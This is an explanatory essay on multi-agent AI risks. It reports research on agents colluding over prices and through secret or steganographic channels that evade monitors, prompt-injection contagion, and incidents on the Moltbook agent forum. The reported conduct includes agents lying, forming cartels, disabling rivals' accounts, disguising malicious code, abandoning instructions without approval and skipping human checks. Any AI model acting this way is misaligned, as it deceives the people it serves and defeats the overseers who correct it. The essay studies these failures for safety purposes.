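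The 2025 lists emphasise that language-model agents communicate through free-form messages. Traditional programs usually exchange data in fixed formats. A booking system, for example, may accept only a date, a name and a number of guests, and it can reject anything else. An agent that reads ordinary language can accept a request that nobody anticipated, which makes it much more useful, but it can also receive a malicious instruction, a secret or a proposal to cheat in the same way.

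Decentralisation adds to the difficulty. A company that runs a team of agents for one task can often put a central planner in charge. But on an open market or a social platform, agents with different owners may have competing aims, and no single party controls them all. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that companies often let agents use a human's account or a shared service account. When a task passes through several agents, the records may not show which one took a particular action.

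They describe security in such systems as "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together. They also argue that an overseer who sees every message may still miss collusion. In their opening illustration, two malicious agents, Mallory and Trudy, post on a message board they share with a human user, Bob. An overseer can see the board and notices nothing wrong, but the agents use messages hidden in their posts to plan how to deceive Bob.

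The strongest forms of steganography make messages with hidden content statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. They used to require the sender and receiver to share a secret key in advance, but a method published in 2026 allows agents to establish one covertly. This creates a problem for some governance proposals that would give agents public cryptographic keys, for example so that others can verify their identity, because agents could use the same keys to confirm that a hidden message came from an accomplice.

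Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that passive monitoring, which reads messages without altering them, may completely miss secret communication between agents. They recommend limiting the harm that undetected agents could do and looking for the effects of secret coordination as well as the messages. This is sound advice for the worst case, but ordinary monitoring is still useful because messages that agents write in plain English are easy to read.

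The group also allows for swarms that nobody set up as an attack. A coordinating agent with a legitimate task might direct others to do something disruptive because it helps complete the task. The right response depends on where the intention came from. Blocking a user's account may stop a human attacker, but if the behaviour came from training, the developer may need to change how it rewards the agents.

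### General intelligence from a group of lesser agents

Both of these lists are mainly about harm from agents that already exist or soon will. Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) look further ahead in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, and argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. Most safety methods assume instead that one company will build AGI as a single system, which the company can test before release.

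They illustrate the mechanism with a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results. The group can produce a report that no member could have produced alone. With enough agents and skills, this division of labour might cover nearly everything people do.

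The economic argument is that the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks. Businesses will often choose a specialist model or a cheaper one that is good enough, and will need to send each task to a suitable agent. Common standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent make these connections easier. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and a patchwork AGI will come later, if at all, but if it becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

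The financial example shows only ordinary teamwork. A company that sells the four agents as one product can test them together, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that developers who deliberately build a modular AGI could include safeguards. They are more worried about a network that nobody designed as a whole, in which agents find one another and exchange or buy skills. A better coordinating agent might suddenly make such a network far more capable. The network might also develop gradually without any coordinator, with no clear moment at which AGI arrives.

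They suggest recognising it by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and by looking for stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information, which they call "intelligence cores". Finding one would require seeing communication across many companies, and private channels would make that much harder.

The proposed safeguards include markets where agents trade under fixed rules, separated from the open internet and the real financial system, and where humans check any action before it affects the outside world. Businesses would have a reason to avoid this separation, because it would remove much of the convenience that is supposed to make these networks grow.

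Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's AI services as a precedent, although Drexler presented many bounded services as an alternative to a single general agent. They fear that such services could together become a general system that nobody is watching. The argument is weaker if single models improve quickly enough to make specialists unnecessary, but the risk would not disappear. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that are already generally intelligent, which might together form a superintelligence through a market or under central coordination.

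### Why testing pairs is not enough

If tests of single agents miss these dangers, researchers could test agents in pairs, but the number of tests grows quickly. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs, so 10 agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500. At one minute per pair, testing the larger group one pair at a time would take almost a year.

Those tests would still miss anything that requires three agents. In the chemistry example, any two of the systems lack a skill that the third provides, so every pair could pass. A thousand agents form 166,167,000 groups of three, and testing them all at the same rate would take more than 300 years.

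Developers can test fewer pairs by testing types of agent rather than every individual agent. If all 1,000 agents run on five models, there are only 15 kinds of pair, including pairs of the same model. But agents that share a model may still have different tools, instructions and memories, and a message from a third agent can change how either member of a pair behaves. Testing two copies also does not show what happens when hundreds of them use the same message board.

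Some proposed systems have this gap. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, acknowledges that its design monitors individual agents and unusual behaviour between pairs but does not analyse the whole network for groups forming a patchwork AGI. Hammond and colleagues suggest simulating large networks with smaller, cheaper models. This makes the cost manageable, but the results apply to larger models only if the small ones behave enough like them.

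### The claim of neglect and its evidence

Hammond and colleagues support their claim that researchers had underappreciated these risks mainly by pointing to gaps in existing work. The well-known surveys of AI safety problems and the vast majority of safety research dealt mostly with single systems. As far as Hammond and colleagues knew, developers ran security tests for the most advanced models only on individual systems. Few studies had examined collusion between agents based on language models.

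Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make a similar case field by field. Cryptographers had long studied how computers can work together when some are faulty or dishonest, but not when they talk freely in ordinary language. Game theorists had studied attackers and defenders, and network scientists had studied how failures spread. AI safety researchers were increasingly interested in hostile attacks, but mostly on single agents. Tomašev and colleagues say that the patchwork route to AGI had received "far less attention" than the single-system route.

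These judgements are informed but not independent, because Schroeder de Witt and at least two co-authors of *Distributional AGI Safety*, Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, had contributed to the Hammond report. Hammond and colleagues also give examples of what was missing but don't count how much research existed on each side.

Other researchers soon used the classification. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, later added an entry on multi-agent risks with the same failure modes and risk factors. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* cites the seven factors but sorts multi-agent risks under its own headings, such as cascading failures and information leakage. Listing the risks in this way made them easier to find and discuss but did not test whether the dangers are real.

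Hammond and colleagues say that most of the risks they describe "have not yet emerged". Only three of their 13 case studies are historical. These cover petrol prices, the 2010 stock market crash and automated weapons, and none involved agents based on language models. Of the other ten, seven summarise earlier research and three are new experiments. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also say that the threats they describe are made possible by multi-agent systems but "not yet widely observed in practice".

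The lists also don't rank the risks by likelihood. Hammond and colleagues say researchers need new tests to find out how likely and severe the risks are. Their report puts price collusion, for which there is evidence from real markets, alongside groups of agents that try to preserve themselves, for which there is none. A developer who could run only a few tests could use the report to identify possible problems, but not to decide which to look for first.

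## What experiments with groups of language-model agents found

A few of the tests that Hammond and colleagues called for had already appeared in 2024, and many more followed. The most informative ones compare the same agents alone and in a group, because agents that misbehave in a group might also have misbehaved alone. Few studies make this comparison, and most instead put agents in a group and look for harm that one agent could hardly cause, such as price-fixing.

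### High prices without an agreement

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two GPT-4 agents competing products to sell in a simulated market. In each of 300 periods, both agents set a price, and each then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents could not exchange messages, and the researchers did not tell them that their competitor was a computer program. Since a language model keeps no memory between calls, each agent wrote down its plans and received them again in the next period.

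Under this market's demand formula, a product costing 1 to make would sell for about 1.47 under ordinary competition and about 1.92 if one monopolist owned both products. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both sets led to prices above the competitive level. One set told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other told them that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. The first set led to much higher prices than the second, some of them above the monopoly level, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. A regulator who read both sets could easily consider them equally harmless.

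Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause in the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such statements affected prices, the researchers restarted the simulation from an early period with one agent's plan replaced by a warning against price wars. That agent then set substantially higher prices. On average, agents also responded to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods. Economists have long held that the threat of such retaliation can sustain tacit collusion.

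The result held when the researchers added random noise, made demand unequal or let different pricing algorithms compete, and a 2026 update reproduced it with GPT-5.2. But the main experiment had only two sellers, and a formula determined what customers bought. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports similar behaviour in a market with several products, where agents chose how much of each to sell and ended up dividing the market between them.

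Two years later, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described a pricing game for three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private back-channel, which the researchers could read, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the agents had no means of direct communication, they still colluded by reading the public listings and matching one another's prices to the penny. The back-channel made the collusion explicit, but someone monitoring only messages would have missed the collusion that happened without it.

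Training can encourage cartels too. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing vending businesses, Claude models lied, threatened rivals, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels, according to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026). William Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also published the Hammond survey. He reports that Anthropic blamed two kinds of training, one in running a business and one in resisting hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for its Opus 4.8 model. Agents still need to resist being cheated by other agents, so developers need a way to teach that without the side effects.

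### How a harmful instruction spreads

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) derives an equation for contagion that, unlike simple doubling, allows for failed attempts and for agents that recover. In each round, the simulated agents are paired at random, and one agent in each pair questions the other. If the questioner has a certain doctored image in its memory, it may pass the image to its partner, and agents that carry the image tend to produce harmful output. An agent recovers when newer images push the doctored one out of its memory.

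Let *c*ₜ be the share of agents that carry the image in round *t*. In a large group, the share in the next round is

*c*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)*c*ₜ + β*c*ₜ(1 − *c*ₜ)/2

Here β is the chance that a questioner with the image passes it to a partner without it, and γ is the chance that a carrier recovers during a round. The division by 2 is there because only half the agents ask questions.

Suppose 20 out of 100 agents carry the image, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.1. About 10 of the carriers ask questions, and about 8 of their partners do not yet have the image. Half of those 8 receive it, which adds 4 carriers, while 2 of the original 20 recover. The total rises to 22 and keeps rising until it levels off at a share of 1 − 2γ/β, or 60 agents. If γ is 0.3 instead, 6 carriers recover in the first round, so the total falls to 18 and continues down to zero, as it does whenever β is no more than twice γ.

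A defence can therefore work without blocking every transmission, as long as agents recover quickly enough. Gu and colleagues had no practical defence that met this condition. In their simulations with 256 agents, using the small model LLaVA-1.5, nearly all the agents had produced the harmful output at least once by round 24. In a run with a million agents, almost all had done so before round 32. The researchers started that run by putting the image into the memories of 1,024 agents to reduce computation, although a caption describes it as starting from one. By their formula, starting from one agent would have taken at least 14 more rounds, a modest delay that doesn't undermine their point about speed.

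The image spread less reliably than the headline figures suggest. In some runs it reached most agents, but few produced the harmful text, or they produced something similar that the strict scoring did not count. Running half the agents on one model and half on another did not stop the spread, but the researchers had designed the image to work on both. Mixing models is probably a better defence against an attacker who doesn't know which ones the agents use.

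Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, showed that a malicious instruction written in ordinary text could spread between agents running on the commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They placed the instruction in an email, document or web page that the first agent in a chain would read. The agents then passed it along, each carrying out the part that suited its job. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the earlier conversation. Once compromised, GPT-4o carried out the malicious task better than the older model, so a more capable model was not necessarily safer.

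Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that met in random pairs. The instruction spread from one compromised agent to everyone in a town of ten in fewer than five turns on average, and in a town of twenty in about six. This happened only if the agents' memory system treated the instruction as important. Otherwise the agents soon stopped recalling it, and the number of compromised agents fell to zero. Lee and Tiwari proposed labelling each message that came from another agent, so that the recipient would not mistake it for a request from the user. Labels and older defences each did little alone, but combinations of the two held the attack back well.

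These experiments all begin with an attacker. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied a possibility closer to the incidents of 2026, in which misaligned ideas or behaviour spread from one agent to another. Anderson reports that they found the risk easy to mitigate for now. This result counts against his argument in the same essay that such spread could be very dangerous, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. His explanation is that researchers may not yet know how to simulate the ideas that would catch on in a large group. He also mentions work by Weckbecker and colleagues on associations that pass between models through innocent-looking text, which would be much harder to filter. Still, the finding by Papadopoulos and colleagues is a good reason not to treat the steep curves of 2024 as forecasts.

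### Conflicting orders and identical habits

Agents can also damage one another's work without an attacker or a bad idea. Anthropic set up three copies of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite a server program in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. The company ran this exercise 120 times for each of several models, with each run lasting up to four hours.

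All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they retaliated. They disabled one another's user accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Each agent's task was harmless by itself. A test of one agent would have shown only whether it could translate the program, because there would have been no other agents to lock out.

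In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent forced the others out or the conflict did not end. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. However, Mythos models often locked out their rivals before negotiating, so greater capability did not simply make the agents gentler.

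Agents can end a conflict in a way their users would not have chosen. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled theirs with a contest to see which of their three programming languages gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own side. The two losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions, though no human had approved the deal.

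Other failures came from agents behaving too similarly. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system that could process only a limited number. They all decided to check for a free place about 30 times a second. One agent doing this would cause little trouble, but together they flooded the system, which in one run received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of a project the same name. These results are direct evidence for the correlated failures predicted in the 2025 lists, although Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude.

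### Giving agents a secret channel

*Colosseum* directly tests whether agents collude when they have the opportunity. The agents work as a team on a shared task, such as assigning software jobs or moving patients between hospitals, and all of them can read the main channel. Two members also get a second channel that the rest of the team cannot see, with no instruction to use it for anything improper.

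They measure collusion by how much the team's result suffers. A group of agents *S* within the team is "Δ-collusive" if

*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x̃*ₛ, *x̄*₋ₛ) ≥ Δ

*F* is the team's score on its task, and *x*\* is the set of choices the team makes when it works normally. The second term is the score when the members of *S* make their collusive choices and everyone else's choices stay at a fixed baseline. If a team normally scores 100 and two members lower the score to 90, those two are collusive for any threshold Δ up to 10. A language model also reads the conversations and rates how collusive they sound.

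Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to collude through the secret channel without being prompted to. But the researchers also found "collusion on paper", their term for when agents planned to collude but often then chose actions that did the team no harm. In these cases, monitoring only messages would raise false alarms, and monitoring only results would miss the attempt.

The word "collusion" may be too strong for some of this behaviour. In one secret message that the researchers give as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a poster-copying job because it suits its skills and suggests that its partner do something else to avoid duplicating work. The rest of the team might object to being left out, but the message reads like ordinary teamwork. A pair could also lower the team's score by planning badly, with no hidden aim. How worrying the result is depends on how much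 the other agents lost.

The experiment also answers a narrower question than the one the OpenAI agents raised, because its agents did not have to create a channel or break a rule to use it. They also did not have to disguise their messages, which models had done in earlier steganography experiments.

Angelo (2026) reports in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* that the company Emergence AI ran eight simulations with leading models and found that agents could easily team up to get round explicit restrictions. Eight simulations are enough to show that this can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

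### Whether safety carries over to the group

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) analyses corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let humans correct it or switch it off, in the case of one agent and one human. Suppose the agent cares only about an action's value to the human, which is equally likely to be 10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. Letting the human decide is worth 5 on average, if the human blocks the action whenever it would be harmful. An agent that is unsure what the human wants therefore has a reason to defer.

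*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent is corrigible by itself.

An example with invented numbers shows one way this could happen. Suppose two such agents work for rival businesses. If one acts while the other waits for its human, the one that acts gains an extra 8 in new customers and the other loses 8. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

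| | Second agent defers | Second agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| First agent defers | 5, 5 | −3, 8 |
| First agent acts | 8, −3 | 0, 0 |

The first agent does better by acting, whatever the second does. It gets 8 instead of 5 if the second defers, and 0 instead of −3 if the second acts. The same is true for the second agent, so both skip the human check and get 0. Each would have deferred if it were alone, and both would have done better if both had deferred. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

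The example also suggests a remedy. A penalty of more than 3 for acting without approval would again make deferring the better choice, whatever the other agent did. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that can always ask a human for supervision, and derives what an agent facing an adversary must believe about the game and about the human's rationality to remain corrigible. Together with the proof by Agrawal and colleagues, this means that developers cannot assume corrigibility will carry over to a group but may be able to create the conditions for it. Both papers study idealised players, so neither indicates how often real language models would fail in this way.

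According to Anderson's summary, Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the underlying model did as a single agent. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that groups were easier to misuse than a single agent in most of the arrangements they tested, but harder to misuse in some. Anderson also cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that a monitor that examines each agent's record separately can miss a harmful task split between several agents. These findings support the claim that a safe agent does not guarantee a safe group, but not the stronger claim that groups are always worse.

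Groups can also make poorer decisions than a single agent with the same information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent showed which was right. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. With most of the models, groups did so in 17% to 36% of 400 trials, and with Mythos 5 in about 85%. The agents either failed to mention what they alone knew or failed to press the point once the others seemed to agree. This matters for plans in which agents check one another, since the one agent that notices a problem may not persuade the rest.

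### How much a group adds to what agents can do

Groups would be more dangerous if they were much better than single agents at harmful tasks. The best evidence so far on whether they are comes from Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities. The company gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for weaknesses in 15 open-source projects, reviewing one another's findings as they went. For comparison, it ran many independent agents, each assigned to a different part of the core code.

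With Mythos Preview, a model released before Mythos 5, the coordinated group found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. The group's longer run and wider search explain most of this difference. The group used 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. The independent agents had been told to look in the core code, and about half of the group's discoveries were outside it. If only vulnerabilities in the core code are counted, the group found roughly five per million tokens and the independent agents about three, which Anthropic considers comparable.

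Coordination therefore brought little or no gain in efficiency where the two methods searched the same code. But it changed what the agents found, as only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. The agents in the group also built their own tools and began to specialise. Anthropic predicts that groups like this will eventually outperform uncoordinated searches. Anderson thinks the test already understates what groups could do in a real attack, where several agents can act before defenders respond and combine weaknesses from different parts of a system, but the experiment did not measure either advantage.

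Groups of agents have often done badly on tasks where they depend on one another's work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and all the games were poor. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each proposed around 900 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts mainly by not editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes.

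In *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in 41 models that anyone can download. Between the first and third generations of the Qwen family, scores for models of roughly the same size rose from 23% to 64% on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Their scores rose only from 44% to 55% on questions about other people's beliefs and feelings, and had barely improved on questions about coordination by generation 2.5. The models answered written questions and did not interact, so this is only indirect evidence about groups. Poor coordination is also partly good for safety, because agents that cannot work together on a game would probably struggle to carry out a complicated plot, but Anthropic's newer models show that this protection may not last.

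### What laboratory groups leave untested

Most of these groups were small. *Colosseum* gave a secret channel to two agents, the conflict over programming languages involved three, and the largest game-building groups had 80. Gu and colleagues simulated a million agents, but those agents did little except chat and exchange images. About 1,200 agents with real tools used the message board that OpenAI discovered in 2026, and results from small groups may not apply at that size. Even between 10 and 80 agents, the share of changes that Anthropic's groups completed fell as the groups grew, much more steeply for some models than for others.

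Anthropic's conflicts, which lasted four hours, and its game projects, which lasted twelve, were also too short for agents to build up reputations, settled habits or long-standing grudges. Anderson suggests that if developers repeatedly remove unwanted groups of agents, the ones that survive will tend to have the most persistent goals. Testing this would require a group that lasts through several rounds of removal. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, comes closer. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents that have worked on shared goals in daily runs for more than a year, with memory files, email and a group chat. However, the project began with only four agents, and one organisation runs it.

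None of these experiments used agents that actually had different owners. The pricing agents represented separate firms, but no firm could change its agent's instructions or complain to a regulator. In the conflict over programming languages, Anthropic wrote all three sets of instructions and could read every agent's reasoning, so it could see at once that the apparent sabotage was a misunderstanding. If the agents had belonged to three companies, each company would have seen only its own agent's side and might well have concluded that it was under attack. Moltbook's agents belonged to many different people, but nobody designed the site as an experiment.

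## Moltbook and the worry about private agent networks

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, with humans as spectators. Agents could post in topic-based communities called "submolts", comment, vote and send one another direct messages. Matt Schlicht, who founded the site with Ben Parr, said AI had written all of its code. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software by Peter Steinberger that turns a language model into a personal assistant. According to the Associated Press's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026), OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, where it can manage files and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal.

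An owner enrolled an agent by sending it a link to a page of instructions. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, the agent then registered an account and sent back a second link, and the owner confirmed ownership with a public post on X (*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, 2026). The agent was also instructed to return after four hours, fetch a fresh page from Moltbook and follow the instructions there. Willison saw a danger in this routine because anyone who controlled the site, whether its owner or an intruder, could give orders to every agent that followed it.

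The site's own counter showed 32,912 agents on 30 January. It had reached 1.5 million after five days, Platformer reported, and about 2.8 million by the time Meta bought the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Meta announced the purchase on 10 March and hired both founders. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* quotes a spokesperson praising the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents.

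Moltbook later became more technical, and a few accounts came to dominate it. The Brazilian magazine Exame analysed 24,538 posts for *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). Ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, whereas the ten busiest wrote 6% in the site's first weeks of fame. Posts with words related to consciousness fell from 5.4% to 1.1% of the sample, and posts about building and running agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. On 1 October the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, hardly more than in March.

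### Accounts, active agents and owners

The number of registered accounts is a poor guide to how many agents were taking part. The cloud security company Wiz examined the site's database on 31 January and found about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million accounts, or roughly 88 accounts each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could register millions of accounts with a simple program, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. Gal Nagli, who led the work, told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could have registered a million agents in minutes.

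Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, counted 55,932 accounts that posted or commented during the first two weeks, less than 4% of 1.5 million. Only 9,838 of them posted five times or more. Four accounts, apparently run together, wrote nearly a third of the comments, and posted almost all of theirs on a single day. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) records one account that published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or one every three or four minutes around the clock.

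Moltbook later began to show which accounts had a confirmed owner. Exame found 214,000 such accounts in October, about 7% of the total. One person can own many agents, so the number of owners may be smaller.

### The open database

Wiz got in within a few minutes. The code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a database key, and Schlicht's AI-built site lacked the settings that should have limited what the key could open. Anyone who found the key could read every agent's login key, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. With an agent's login key, an outsider could post as that agent. Moltbook's team closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz first contacted them. The site went offline for about 44 hours and reset every key, so all the agents had to log in again.

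The private conversations are the closest thing to direct evidence about private channels on Moltbook. Participants could expect privacy from the public and from owners who never looked, but the site stored the messages unencrypted, and for a time anyone on the internet could read them. If each conversation had two participants, at most 8,120 accounts were involved, about 0.5% of those registered. Wiz reports that some conversations contained passwords for other services, including keys to OpenAI accounts. It mentions no plots, but its researchers were looking for security holes and deleted the data afterwards, so this is only weak evidence that there were none.

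A stranger could also change posts, as Wiz showed by editing one. This was arguably a worse flaw than the leak, because an attacker could have put instructions into a popular post for thousands of agents to read. Willison had already called OpenClaw his pick for the software "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster", referring to the space shuttle that exploded in 1986. He was thinking of prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text it reads for an order from its owner. An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook had access to private data, read strangers' text and could send messages out, so a successful injection could make it reveal its owner's secrets.

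### What the agents posted

Attackers did try this. Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam, of the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, were running an archive called the Moltbook Observatory within four days of the launch. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* reports that more than 2% of the analysed content contained hidden instructions aimed at other agents, and that nearly 20% of posts concerned cryptocurrency or automated finance. Accounts with names such as "TheHackerMan" were among the most prolific manipulators. Riegler attributed their behaviour to human instructions. An assessment of the first 72 hours counted 506 injection attempts. Tran's *Lessons from Moltbook* (2026) notes that researchers traced most of the activity they observed to a single actor.

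A larger study by 10a Labs, *When Agents Talk* (2026), covers 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts up to 13 February. The study used a language model to sort the posts and classed 18.28% as harmful. Most of these fall into a "manipulative" category for things like flattery, scare tactics and demands for obedience, which the paper acknowledges may be too broad. The figure for malicious posts, 1.48%, is more reliable because a security specialist checked them by hand. These posts tried to get agents to reveal passwords, run commands on their owners' computers or install untrusted add-ons.

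The malicious posts often appeared in ordinary discussions about how to make agents work better, where an agent looking for advice would be likely to read them. 10a Labs also found two spam campaigns, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. A few people could therefore reach a large number of agents, even if none of those agents had aims of its own.

### How much of it humans wrote

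Humans shaped what the agents wrote in several ways that outside observers can't tell apart. An owner typically wrote the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and rules for posting. The owner could also tell the agent to publish something specific, or bypass it and post under its name.

Li tried to separate them by timing. An agent that follows its four-hour routine should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who steps in will make the intervals less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give a score of 0, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as showing human influence. Of the accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% into the human-influenced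 group and the rest in between.

These percentages are rough. An agent may wake on schedule and find nothing worth posting, so its posts can be unevenly spaced without any human involvement. An agent that posts at regular intervals may still be repeating what its owner told it to say. The outage, Li's main check on the method, yields conflicting evidence, and Li's explanations for it contradict each other. Li reports that irregular posters dominated the first six hours after the restart, because every agent's owner had to log it in again. But Li also reports that the share of regular posters reached 47.9% over the first few days, which Li attributes to those agents not needing to be set up again by hand.

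Li's search for the origins of six famous themes is more useful. The themes included the lobster religion "Crustafarianism" and manifestos against humanity, and Li could not trace any of the six to a clearly autonomous account. Talk of secret languages had the least certain origin. It fell only from 0.75% to 0.48% of content after the outage, whereas hostility to humans fell to about a seventh of its earlier share.

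The public conversations were also shallow. Almost 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with the usual 20% to 30% in human social networks. Agents would have to answer one another to plan something together, and they seldom did so in public.

### The screenshots about private channels

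The posts that caused the most alarm seemed to show agents asking for encrypted channels or a language that humans could not read. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, and mentioned that agents were discussing how to speak privately. Platformer reported that the screenshots he was quoting were fake. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, looked into the three most widely shared screenshots on the subject. He traced two to people marketing messaging apps for AI agents, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

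According to the forum post on Moltbook, it is misleading to call all this fake. One of the advertised tools, ClaudeConnect, did let agents communicate privately, and the agent that promoted it openly said it worked for the app's creator. This is a fair point about the tool, but the advertisement is poor evidence that any agent wanted privacy. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026) suggests setting aside whether agents "really" mean what they write and asking whether their posts have real causes and effects. By that standard, the advertisement had a real cause, a person with a product, and would have mattered if many other agents had started using the app.

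Agents would probably have produced some posts of this kind unprompted. Kahn (2026) explains in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that language models learn from science fiction about conspiring machines and from forums where people often ask to continue in private. Their training data also includes press coverage of a 2017 experiment in which two Facebook chatbots learning to bargain over books, hats and balls drifted from English into a shorthand. Those bots changed their language because training rewarded good deals but not good English. Moltbook's agents ran on finished models that no longer learned from their conversations in this way. Willison told the New York Times that most of the content was "complete slop", with bots acting out science-fiction scenes for one another.

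That explanation covers where the posts came from better than what they might lead to. OpenClaw agents keep memory files, and whatever one agent posts becomes part of the text that others respond to, so their behaviour can change even though the model does not. Kahn concedes that when agents have real tools, the difference between imitating a plot and carrying one out may hardly matter. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers behind the 2017 experiment, told him that future agents trained to cooperate might well develop private ways of communicating.

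Karpathy soon called Moltbook "a dumpster fire" and urged people not to run such agents on their own computers. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that Karpathy had tried the system only on an isolated machine and was scared even then. But he was still interested in its scale. Nobody had ever connected so many capable agents, each with its own data and tools, through a lasting shared space, and he thought the wider effects would be hard to predict. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, likewise described Moltbook as a giant shared scratchpad and asked whether agents might use it to influence newcomers and coordinate on a large scale.

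### The argument of the forum post

The forum post took this concern further and argued that private collusion was probably already happening. Its reasoning has four steps.

1. Tools for private communication between agents exist, and an agent may decide for itself what to tell its owner.
2. The population is enormous, with nearly three million agents on Moltbook and many more elsewhere.
3. Agents have incentives to use these tools, because many AI systems already appear to have goals that private cooperation would serve.
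4. With the means, the numbers and the incentives in place, it is hard to be confident that no private collusion is going on "to any meaningful degree".

The author imagined agents reasoning together all night while their owners slept, improving one another's software and perhaps finding solutions that none could find alone. The agents might then publish the results in a form that humans could not easily read but later models would learn from. Owners could switch their agents off, but many would not, because they did not know about the risk or because they found their agent's private conversations charming.

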